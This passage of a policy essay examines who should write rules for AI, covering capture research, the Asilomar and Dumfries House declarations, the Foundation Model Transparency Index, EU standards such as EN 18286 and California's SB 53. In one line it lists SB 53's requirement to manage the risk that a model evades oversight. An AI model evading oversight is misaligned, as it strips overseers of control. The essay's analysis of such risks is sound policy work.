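*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of capture in AI policy. The researchers interviewed 17 experts about which policy outcomes in the United States could amount to capture and how the industry exerts influence. The experts worried mainly about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Most of these outcomes are closer to an industry weakening its rules than to Stigler's account of firms seeking regulation.

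The experts most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | What it involves | Experts who named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems policymakers discuss at all | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying for or against particular policies | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing what researchers study and conclude | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers get to know | 9 |
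| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

The numbers show how many experts thought of a channel, which may differ from how much it matters. An expert can watch a chief executive testify before Congress but will probably never hear about a private briefing. With only 17 experts interviewed, the gap between nine and seven means little. The interviews also provide more evidence about what the industry does, the last part of Carpenter and Moss's test, than about whether policy shifted.

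Records of the drafting itself would help more. In 2023, Billy Perrigo of *Time* magazine reported on documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022. The company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 shouldn't automatically count as "high-risk" under the AI Act. The European Parliament's later text matched that position, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI's lobbying was the cause, because other companies were lobbying too and legislators may have had their own reasons.

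Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stronger transparency and ethics rules, better access for civil society and procedural safeguards. None of these measures requires outsiders to write the rules, and they would make capture harder almost regardless of who does.

### Declarations

Outsiders who write norms for AI have mostly produced either declarations, which set out principles, or scorecards, which grade companies. The Future of Life Institute has tried both, starting with a declaration. The EU code is different because a law backs it.

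In January 2017 the institute brought AI researchers, executives and scholars from other fields to Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The organisers collected proposals from earlier reports, and the participants argued over them in small groups. The final list, the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, included only principles that at least 90% of the participants supported. More than a thousand AI researchers signed them, as did Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018.

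A 90% rule favours statements that are hard to oppose. One principle asks teams developing AI to cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. It doesn't define what counts as cutting corners, so nobody could show that a laboratory had done it. Company leaders also took part, so the principles were never purely the work of outsiders.

The Université de Montréal consulted more widely. It published seven draft principles in 2017, then held workshops where more than 500 citizens, experts and officials discussed imagined near-future cases in areas such as health care, schools and the courts. The final Montréal Declaration, published in December 2018, has ten principles. The process gave a say to people who might bear the risks. However, the participants were volunteers rather than a representative sample, and companies remain free to ignore the declaration.

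The Dumfries House Principles of December 4, 2026 had far more powerful participants and a more private process. The Ditchley Foundation, an outside body, ran the drafting through confidential talks. According to Ditchley (2026), people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed to the text, alongside people from government, universities and civil society.

The firms also probably didn't sign anything. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls several of them signatories, but Ditchley's announcement mentions contributors and no signatures, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the text has no list of signatories. Microsoft's involvement is therefore weaker evidence that firms accept outsiders' rules than a signature on a finished text would be.

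Some of the five-page document is quite specific. Faisal reports that under it, a human must make any decision to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom. People should also be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security. Other parts restrict nobody, such as the first principle, which calls AI "an essential engine of human progress".

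No organisation checks whether companies follow the principles. Thesis9 argues that they could still be useful, because campaigners and journalists can quote them against a company that breaks them. This should work best where outsiders can see the breach, as when a patient finds there is no human to appeal to. Very few people outside a laboratory could tell whether it had shown "prudence at the frontier".

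### Ethics washing

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical language or an ethics committee to look responsible and hold off binding rules. In 2019 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge against a group he had served on, the 52 experts appointed by the European Commission to write ethics guidelines for AI. Many members came from industry, and by Metzinger's count only four were ethicists. His task was to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Metzinger wrote that other members pressed to remove that phrase and the word "non-negotiable". The published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead.

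The soft guidelines Metzinger complained about did not prevent a hard rule on one of his red lines, since the AI Act of 2024 bans some forms of social scoring. But the Act leaves out military AI, including autonomous weapons. *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), by the legal scholar Elettra Bietti, warns against treating all ethical work as a cover for industry. Legislators need arguments about what to forbid, and declarations are one place to work them out.

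There is no record of how firms use the Dumfries House Principles, which were a day old when commentators began to judge them. A charge of ethics washing should rest on evidence that firms are using them to resist legislation. Ditchley states that the principles don't aim to prescribe a regulatory system. Hassabis praised the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Both remarks would suit a company that wanted to avoid a law. But OpenAI and Anthropic had each published plans for federal legislation earlier in the year, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is seeking a global agreement on AI.

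### Turning a norm into a score

A scorecard replaces a broad principle with questions that a researcher can answer yes or no. The best-documented example in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in October 2023. It grades the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) says the index is meant to encourage developers to share more about how they build and release these models.

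The norm is that a developer should be open about its work. The index divides this into 100 items, each with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 items concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern how people use it and what happens afterwards. No company earned the point for measuring and reporting how far its training data overlap with the tests it uses to demonstrate its model's abilities. If they overlap a lot, a high test score may reflect memory rather than ability.

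For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit reports on their own practices. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team searched public documents itself. Two researchers separately scored each of the 13 companies on every item. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the remaining 138 cases by discussion. Each company received its draft score and had a week to respond. The replies raised scores by almost ten points on average, partly because firms corrected mistakes and partly because they updated what they disclosed.

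The wording of an item affects how much a developer must disclose to earn a point. In earlier editions, a developer could earn one for a vague description of its model's capabilities, such as "text generation". In the 2025 edition, the developer has to say which capabilities it specifically trained the model to improve. The researchers made this and several other items stricter because the old answers had been useless.

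| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers' search | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies' reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies' reports, researchers' search for six | 41 | 95 |

IBM got the top score in 2025, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies were most secretive about what goes into a model, scoring an average of 9.2 out of 34 points in that category. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored three or less there.

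The evidence that firms changed in response is strongest for 2024, when companies published new information on an average of 16.6 items each, in reports they wrote at the researchers' request. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the index, together with other interventions, drives improvement. This is plausible for those disclosures, since nothing else obviously prompted them. But some of the increase came from a change in procedure. In 2023 companies got credit only for information the researchers could find, while in 2024 they could supply missing information themselves.

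The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers added several secretive companies. Comparing only the companies scored in both years removes the effect of the added companies, but not of the changed items. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon lost two points, Anthropic five, Google six, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral, a French developer, 37. Some of those losses may only reflect harder questions, but a few companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 and left them out a year later.

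Cooperation also fell, from fourteen companies submitting reports in 2024 to seven in 2025. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy, and another that it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Publicity seems to put some pressure on well-known firms, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that such firms want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

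The index may have had more effect through legislators. According to Wan and colleagues, who built the index and are therefore judging their own work, the 2023 edition contributed to the AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. If so, a scorecard that companies could ignore helped to produce binding duties.

A high score doesn't mean that a company behaves well. A developer earns the point for naming its outside testers whether or not it acted on their findings, and disclosing water use counts as much as disclosing risk tests. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to judge conduct more directly. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the summer 2026 edition. Anthropic came first and led five of the six areas, but the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements".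 Expert grades can take such matters into account, but they are harder to reproduce than a yes-or-no answer about whether a document exists, because another panel might weigh the same conduct differently.

### Access, mandate and money

Opponents of outside authors say that people who have never seen inside an AI company can't write good rules for one. The dispute over perplexity, which OpenAI had tracked in private, supports them. But the transparency scores show that companies cause much of this ignorance. Outsiders know least about training data and computing power because most developers choose not to describe them. A firm has a weak argument when it withholds information and then dismisses its critics as uninformed. Outsiders can write a rule requiring disclosure without inside knowledge. They also don't need access to a model to decide that a human must make the final decision to kill.

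AI may also help outsiders make better use of public information. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues ran an AI agent alongside their own search. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 items per company and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its work. The agent ran on Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies under review.

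A second objection is that nobody elected the academics and campaigners. Nobody elected the companies' boards either, so the lack of a mandate is a better argument for having a parliament approve the text than for preferring one unelected author to another. Outsiders also have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry, any of which might try to influence an AI regulator. A lawyers' association is an outsider, but it could profit from a rule that stopped chatbots giving legal advice, so its rules would need the same scrutiny as a developer's.

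The most damaging objection is that large technology companies fund many academics, which undermines the claim that outsiders are disinterested. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the published CVs of 135 computer scientists working on AI at four leading North American universities. They could determine the funding of 83, and 48 of those (58%) had received money from large technology companies. In a smaller group of 33 who wrote about AI ethics, 32 had some financial tie, counting internships and joint appointments.

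These figures measure contact with the industry and don't establish whether it changed anyone's conclusions. An internship ten years ago counts as a tie, and the four universities are unusually close to the technology industry. The Abdallas compare the industry to tobacco companies, which paid for academic research for decades and whose effect on conclusions is easier to see. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) studied 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 39 that concluded it was harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. No comparable study has sorted proposals for AI rules by who paid their authors.

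Campaign groups need money too. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research in 2015, two years before Asilomar and eight years before he founded xAI, which the institute now grades. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, which would help, but foundations and governments also have views about AI. Disclosing conflicts of interest is easier. Kevin Klyman, a lead author on the 2025 transparency index, took a job that October at Google, which scored in the middle of the table. The paper reports the move, states that the team had already settled the scores and that Klyman then left the project, and names the colleague who reviewed his work.

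## The case for standards bodies

Firms that write their own rules have money at stake, and outsiders often lack access to the technology. Supporters of standards bodies would put both on one committee, under a procedure that neither side designed for that purpose. Standards bodies are mostly private non-profit organisations that publish agreed technical specifications for things such as paper sizes and fire doors. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide and share a committee on AI. CEN and CENELEC bring together the national standards bodies of Europe.

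The main appeal of standards bodies is their procedure, which is much older than today's AI developers. Anyone with an interest in a subject can apply to take part through a national body. Committees decide by consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition from any important interest on a major point. This doesn't require unanimity, but a committee isn't supposed to simply outvote its consumer groups or its manufacturers. A firm that has argued over a text for two years should also find it hard to call the result unworkable.

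Standards also cross borders more easily than most rules. Every national member of CEN and CENELEC must adopt a European standard, so a company selling in 30 countries can work from one text. No Chinese developer signed the White House Accord, but Chinese companies help to write ISO's AI standards. In early 2025 a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee that writes them, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

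Consensus also lets a determined objector soften a text. An expert who worked on both the international and the European AI standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that requirements cost industry a lot of money, and that ISO and IEC texts often ended up as recommendations because of lobbying.

### How a committee makes a standard

After someone proposes a standard, the national members vote on whether to develop it. A working group of experts then drafts the text. In European working groups, these experts speak for themselves and their employers rather than for their countries.

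The draft next goes to public enquiry. National bodies collect comments, and the working group has to deal with them. Anyone in a member country can comment without joining the national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national bodies then hold a formal vote on the final text. At ISO, it passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

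An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. EN 18286, the first European standard written to support the AI Act, took slightly longer. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet requirements.

| Step | What happens | Usual time | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National members decide whether to start | About three months | European Commission requests AI standards, May 2023 |
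| Drafting | Working group writes the text | One to two years | Draft ready by autumn 2025 |
| Enquiry | National bodies collect comments | 12 weeks, then months of answering them | From autumn 2025 |
| Formal vote | National bodies approve or reject the text | Eight weeks | Closed June 11, 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC issue the standard | One or two months | July 2026 |

In October 2025, with the AI standards running late, CEN and CENELEC agreed to publish drafts without a formal vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard, which would hurt campaign groups most because commenting is often their only formal power. The national bodies seem not to have skipped the vote for EN 18286,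 since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a reseller's catalogue page, lists one.

### What the AI Act leaves to standards

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements, such as that a toy must not poison a child, and left the details to standards bodies. The European Commission requests a standard, reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The text is then a harmonised standard, and the law presumes that any product following it meets the requirements it covers. A company may prove compliance another way, but that usually costs more and the outcome is less certain.

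The AI Act applies this method to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of most high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, so the standard matters more than it would if an outside inspector had to approve each product. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties, and the EU code serves a similar purpose for them.

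The Act requires a high-risk system's remaining risk to be "acceptable" and its training data to be sufficiently representative, but it gives no figure for either. JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is filling in these details. The Commission's request covers risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and the assessment of compliance. According to a Luxembourg government fact sheet on Portail Qualité, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, so the total gives little idea of how much of the Act has a usable standard.

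So far only one part does. The Commission published the reference to EN 18286 on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard gives companies a clear way to meet Article 17, the Act's duty to run a quality management system, but they can't use it to show that their data are representative or their software accurate. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it announces that it "changes everything".

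### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already get a certificate for managing AI well under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. An organisation of any size can apply it. The organisation must write an AI policy, make named people responsible, and assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society. It then chooses from a list of 38 controls and must explain any it leaves out. It must also audit itself, have its managers review the results and correct any problems. An outside certification firm inspects all this and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years, with annual checks.

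The certificate covers the organisation's procedures. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. The auditor will ask for the company's policy on bias, its latest risk assessment and proof that someone acted on it. The auditor doesn't have to test the software on a thousand CVs to see whether it ranks women lower. A product standard could require that test and set the largest acceptable gap. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can meet every requirement and the harm may still be there.

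Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was asking Anthropic and OpenAI for more details of recent safety incidents. Anthropic's auditors had never certified how the models would behave, so the incidents don't show that the auditors made a mistake.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that when results are hard to measure, regulators should require firms to plan how they will meet public goals. The same argument supports certifying firms' procedures. It is weaker for CV-sorting software, whose results are easier to measure than those of frontier models because researchers have tested hiring decisions for bias for decades.

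When JTC 21 began work on quality management, US technology companies pushed for it to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the same expert told Corporate Europe Observatory. The Commission ruled that out. ISO's standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO's definition, a company could have weighed possible harm to people's rights against possible profit. The committee eventually agreed to go through the ISO text line by line and keep what fitted. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

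EN 18286 came out of that compromise. The outcome is evidence that large companies don't simply get the text they want, although stopping them took a public authority with the power to refuse the standard. EN 18286 is still a standard for a company's procedures, as Article 17 requires. Other articles of the Act cover whether the ranking software treats women fairly, and the standards for those articles aren't finished.

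### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory built one, mainly by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added people whom others described as members, and a few from conference pages and similar sources. It found 143 people, including 54 from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Corporations and consultancies together made up 55%, and civil society 9%. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for US companies, including four current employees each of Microsoft and IBM.

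The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the list covers at most about 70% of them, and the researchers couldn't confirm every claim of membership. The count may also overstate the commercial share, because a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason to advertise a seat on the committee than a civil servant does. The researchers, however, saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

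A second survey, which a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness chaired by a trade unionist sent to members in March 2025, gave a different result. According to the European Commission, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

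Much of the difference could come from how each survey classified consultants. If the 24 consultants on Corporate Europe Observatory's list had called themselves independent, the industry share would fall from 55% to 38%. Which label is right depends on who pays them, and consultants don't have to name their clients. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so the public can't check them either.

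National committees decide how each country votes on the European text. Some publish their member lists, which makes them better evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half the members of the French and British committees came from industry, as did 30 of the 52 members in the Netherlands. Civil society made up 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 members of the British one.

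A head count can also fail to show who does the work. An officer on one national committee said that about 20 people follow its work and at most five write the standards. Shrishak argued that the chance to write matters a lot because drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, and a company that already has an internal policy can submit it. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that the Microsoft employee who had edited ISO/IEC 42001 was also JTC 21's editor for that subject. Another expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries raised similar points and all turned out to have the same line manager.

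Large companies do not hold every important post. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

### What taking part costs

Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and a national body may charge a membership fee. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that attending the meetings while collecting members' feedback was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. A small charity will struggle to keep up with one national body, while a multinational can join the body in every country where it has a branch.

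EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standard-setting. They receive EU funding but have no vote. According to the European Commission, the consumer group ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year, the environmental group ECOS €833,000 and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000. This money covers all their work on standards, of which AI is a small part. Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million.

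An official evaluation in June 2025 found that this funding covers most of the four organisations' costs, but that they are still held back by the length of the process, the cost of following it and a shortage of people who know how standards work. International committees are harder still to take part in, because recognition at CEN and CENELEC doesn't give an organisation a place at ISO. This matters in Europe too, since about 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's are direct copies of international ones. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said that taking part at both levels would require double the resources.

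### The reply from the standards bodies

CEN and CENELEC answer that anyone can comment at the enquiry stage and that they have told the public more about the AI standards than usual. In a statement the European Commission attached to its own reply, they point to JTC 21's website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. National bodies also cast the final vote, so a company with experts in seven delegations can repeat its arguments in meetings but still has to persuade each national committee to win its vote.

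Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee at the time, conceded part of the criticism. He told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, and that many of those involved prefer best-practice standards to enforceable requirements.

The Commission argues that industry has to be involved because writing these standards takes people who build AI systems, and because companies are their main users. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups to apply here too. The Commission replies that those rules would exclude every AI provider and much of the expertise with them.

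That is a fair reason not to exclude people, but a poor reason to hide who they work for. Under the code of conduct for CEN and CENELEC meetings, participants must not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. On the internal platform, even the Commission, which has seven officials registered as observers, can see only which national body appointed each expert.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave. On November 25, 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman credited the Commission with a meaningful review of the standards and with efforts to involve more of civil society, and also urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so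 it doesn't settle whether industry has too much influence on JTC 21.

### Late standards, later duties

The Commission wanted the AI standards in 2025, but none was ready by the end of the year. According to the dates in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the draft on record-keeping was due to go to public enquiry in February 2025 but went in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* shows that the cybersecurity draft reached the same stage more than eight months late. The draft on risk management, probably the most important, also went to enquiry in May 2026.

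Most high-risk duties were to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them. These are the dates as they stand in December 2026:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the Act lists, such as hiring, education and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

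The legislators cited both the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay, so JTC 21 isn't responsible for all of it. Some people who spoke to Corporate Europe Observatory suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing the committee to keep the work at ISO. They offered no proof, and an argument over a badly fitting ISO text could have taken a year anyway.

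Companies gain from the delay whatever caused it. A system already on the market when the requirements take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that launches its CV-sorting software in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version for years without meeting the requirements.

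The new timetable is also tight. The record-keeping standard is due for publication on May 30, 2027. EN 18286 was referenced in the Official Journal about three months after its adoption. At that pace, the record-keeping standard would have full legal effect about three months before the duty begins, provided that the draft, already delayed by 15 months, isn't delayed again. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards fail, but told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to.

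### Private authors and public law

Lawyers have long asked how a private body can write rules with legal effect. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it. The Court could accept this because the Commission requests the standard, monitors the work and decides whether to publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

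This reasoning works best for technical matters such as the strength of stone. The Commission's request also asks CEN and CENELEC to reduce risks to fundamental rights. According to the European Ombudsman's September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, they will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to design AI systems. One such choice is how much worse a hiring tool may perform for disabled applicants, which people normally expect a parliament or a court to decide. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry's role in setting standards could weaken the limits on AI systems that act on their own.

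The Commission's defence is that it has the last word. It reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. It can refuse to publish a reference to a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. But the Commission also says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the law's requirements. If the law requires only that risk be "acceptable", many different texts would pass, and the committee would choose among them.

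The other legal objection is that people had to buy the text. Standards bodies hold copyright in their standards and sell them, and the income helps pay for the work. In 2018 the non-profits Public.Resource.Org (US) and Right to Know (Ireland) asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the sellers' commercial interests, and a lower EU court agreed. On March 5, 2024, the Court of Justice overruled them both. It held that the public interest in reading harmonised standards outweighs those commercial interests because the standards are part of EU law.

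The Court ordered disclosure without deciding whether copyright can protect such a text. The European Commission reads the ruling narrowly, as granting a right of access only once a standard's reference is published in the Official Journal. On that reading, the right has covered EN 18286 since October 2026. It does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, or ISO/IEC 42001, which has no such reference under the AI Act. If free access does reduce sales, standards bodies will need more money from public funds or from their members, many of which are companies.

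## The case for firms drafting and regulators approving or enforcing

A government can use a firm's knowledge without relying on its goodwill by having the firm write the rules and punishing it for breaking them. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite called this "enforced self-regulation". He proposed it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982) because detailed government rules are slow and costly, and trusting companies to regulate themselves is naive.

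Under this model, the law requires each company to write rules for its own hazards. Citizens' groups can comment on the rules before a regulator approves them or sends them back as too weak. The legislature sets a minimum that every company's rules must meet. For coal mines, it might tell the regulator to approve rules so that deaths halve by a certain year. Each company also employs its own inspectors, and government inspectors check that the company inspectors are independent and tough. Breaking the approved rules is an offence.

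Under the model, the company's compliance director must also tell the regulator whenever management overrules the company's inspectors. Failing to do so is a crime. The inspectors' other reports stay confidential, so they have less reason to soften them. If OpenAI's executives did disregard internal safety warnings in 2026, as the *New York Times* reported, this duty would have brought those warnings to a regulator.

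Braithwaite used the example of company accounts to show why a firm's own rules can be easier to enforce. Many countries require accounts to be "true and fair", and a company in court can usually find an expert to say that its accounts meet that standard. A much more detailed law would suit some businesses and hamper others. But if a company has written down how it values its stock and a regulator has approved the method, a prosecutor only has to show that the company used a different one.

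No industry had the whole system in 1982, but some had parts of it. US coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and a federal agency approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for not following the plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive imprisoned for breaking rules that a company had written and a government had approved.

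### Strengths and weaknesses

Braithwaite claimed eleven advantages for the model. Five concern the rules themselves, which would fit each company, change faster, leave room for new methods, cover more hazards and spare companies from following two rulebooks. At some Australian slaughterhouses, for example, health officials wanted the floors washed often, while safety officials wanted them dry because the workers carried knives. Under enforced self-regulation, each slaughterhouse could propose its own solution without setting a precedent for the others.

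Companies would also be more committed to rules they had written. Since 1977, US officials had granted about 600 requests to replace a standard mine safety rule with one designed for a particular mine. The officials believed they rarely had to cite a company for breaking its replacement rule. This is weak evidence, because companies that ask for a different rule probably find it easier to follow.

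The last five advantages concern enforcement. Industry would pay for most inspections, inspectors would catch more offenders, companies would discipline more of them, prosecutors would win more cases, and managers would usually find it easier to comply than to fight their compliance director. At one drug factory that Braithwaite visited, three company inspectors arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year and gave notice.

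Braithwaite also listed weaknesses, and he and Ayres returned to them in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which includes a revised version of the article. Regulators would have to approve many more rules, and companies would have to pay to get theirs approved. Courts might not accept private texts as law, and separate rules for each firm could weaken the moral force of laws that ought to apply to everyone. Firms would work so closely with their regulator that they could capture it more easily, and they might write rules that let them evade the purpose of the law. A company can't command obedience as well as a government can, and its compliance staff would never be fully independent.

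AI has so few frontier labs that the number of rules to approve would be a small problem, but each approval would be much harder than in mine safety. Officials who understood mines needed about three person-days to deal with a request to change a mine safety rule. The US government still lacks the expertise that Khan thinks is needed to evaluate a frontier model.

To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite would give public interest groups the right to see everything the regulator sees, take part in the negotiations and take firms to court on the same terms as the regulator.

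### What California requires of AI developers

California adopted half of this model in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, but no one has to approve it. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

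The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

- using national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has crossed them
- applying safeguards according to the test results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
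- updating the framework
- protecting the files of unreleased models from theft or tampering
- identifying and responding to serious safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight

The Act addresses catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't define how capable a model must be to pose such a risk, or which safeguards are enough. It also doesn't give any official the power to set a threshold, demand a safeguard, send back a weak framework or stop a release. A company arguably complies with the item on outside parties by writing that it uses them when it sees fit.

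The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a framework, misleads the public about following it, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own rules. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the Act counts as large.

SB 53 closely resembles one of Braithwaite's examples, the US rules on oil spills. Oil companies had to write a plan for preventing spills and could be fined $5,000 a day for departing from it, but the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only if oil had spilled. The companies still had to follow the agency's guidelines. They also needed a professional engineer to certify that the plan was sound, and SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

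In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of California's AI safety bill, said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill followed a "trust, but verify" approach recommended by the governor's expert group. That version would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

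### The incentive to promise less

Each promise a company adds to its framework gives it another way to break the law, and leaving the promise out usually carries no risk. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for cyber-attack skills at least 30 days before release, and another promises to test "as appropriate". If both test a week before release, only the first has clearly broken its rules, so a lawyer would advise it to adopt the second developer's wording.

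The regulator in Braithwaite's model would send the vague version back, but nobody in California can. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, as saying of the developers, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

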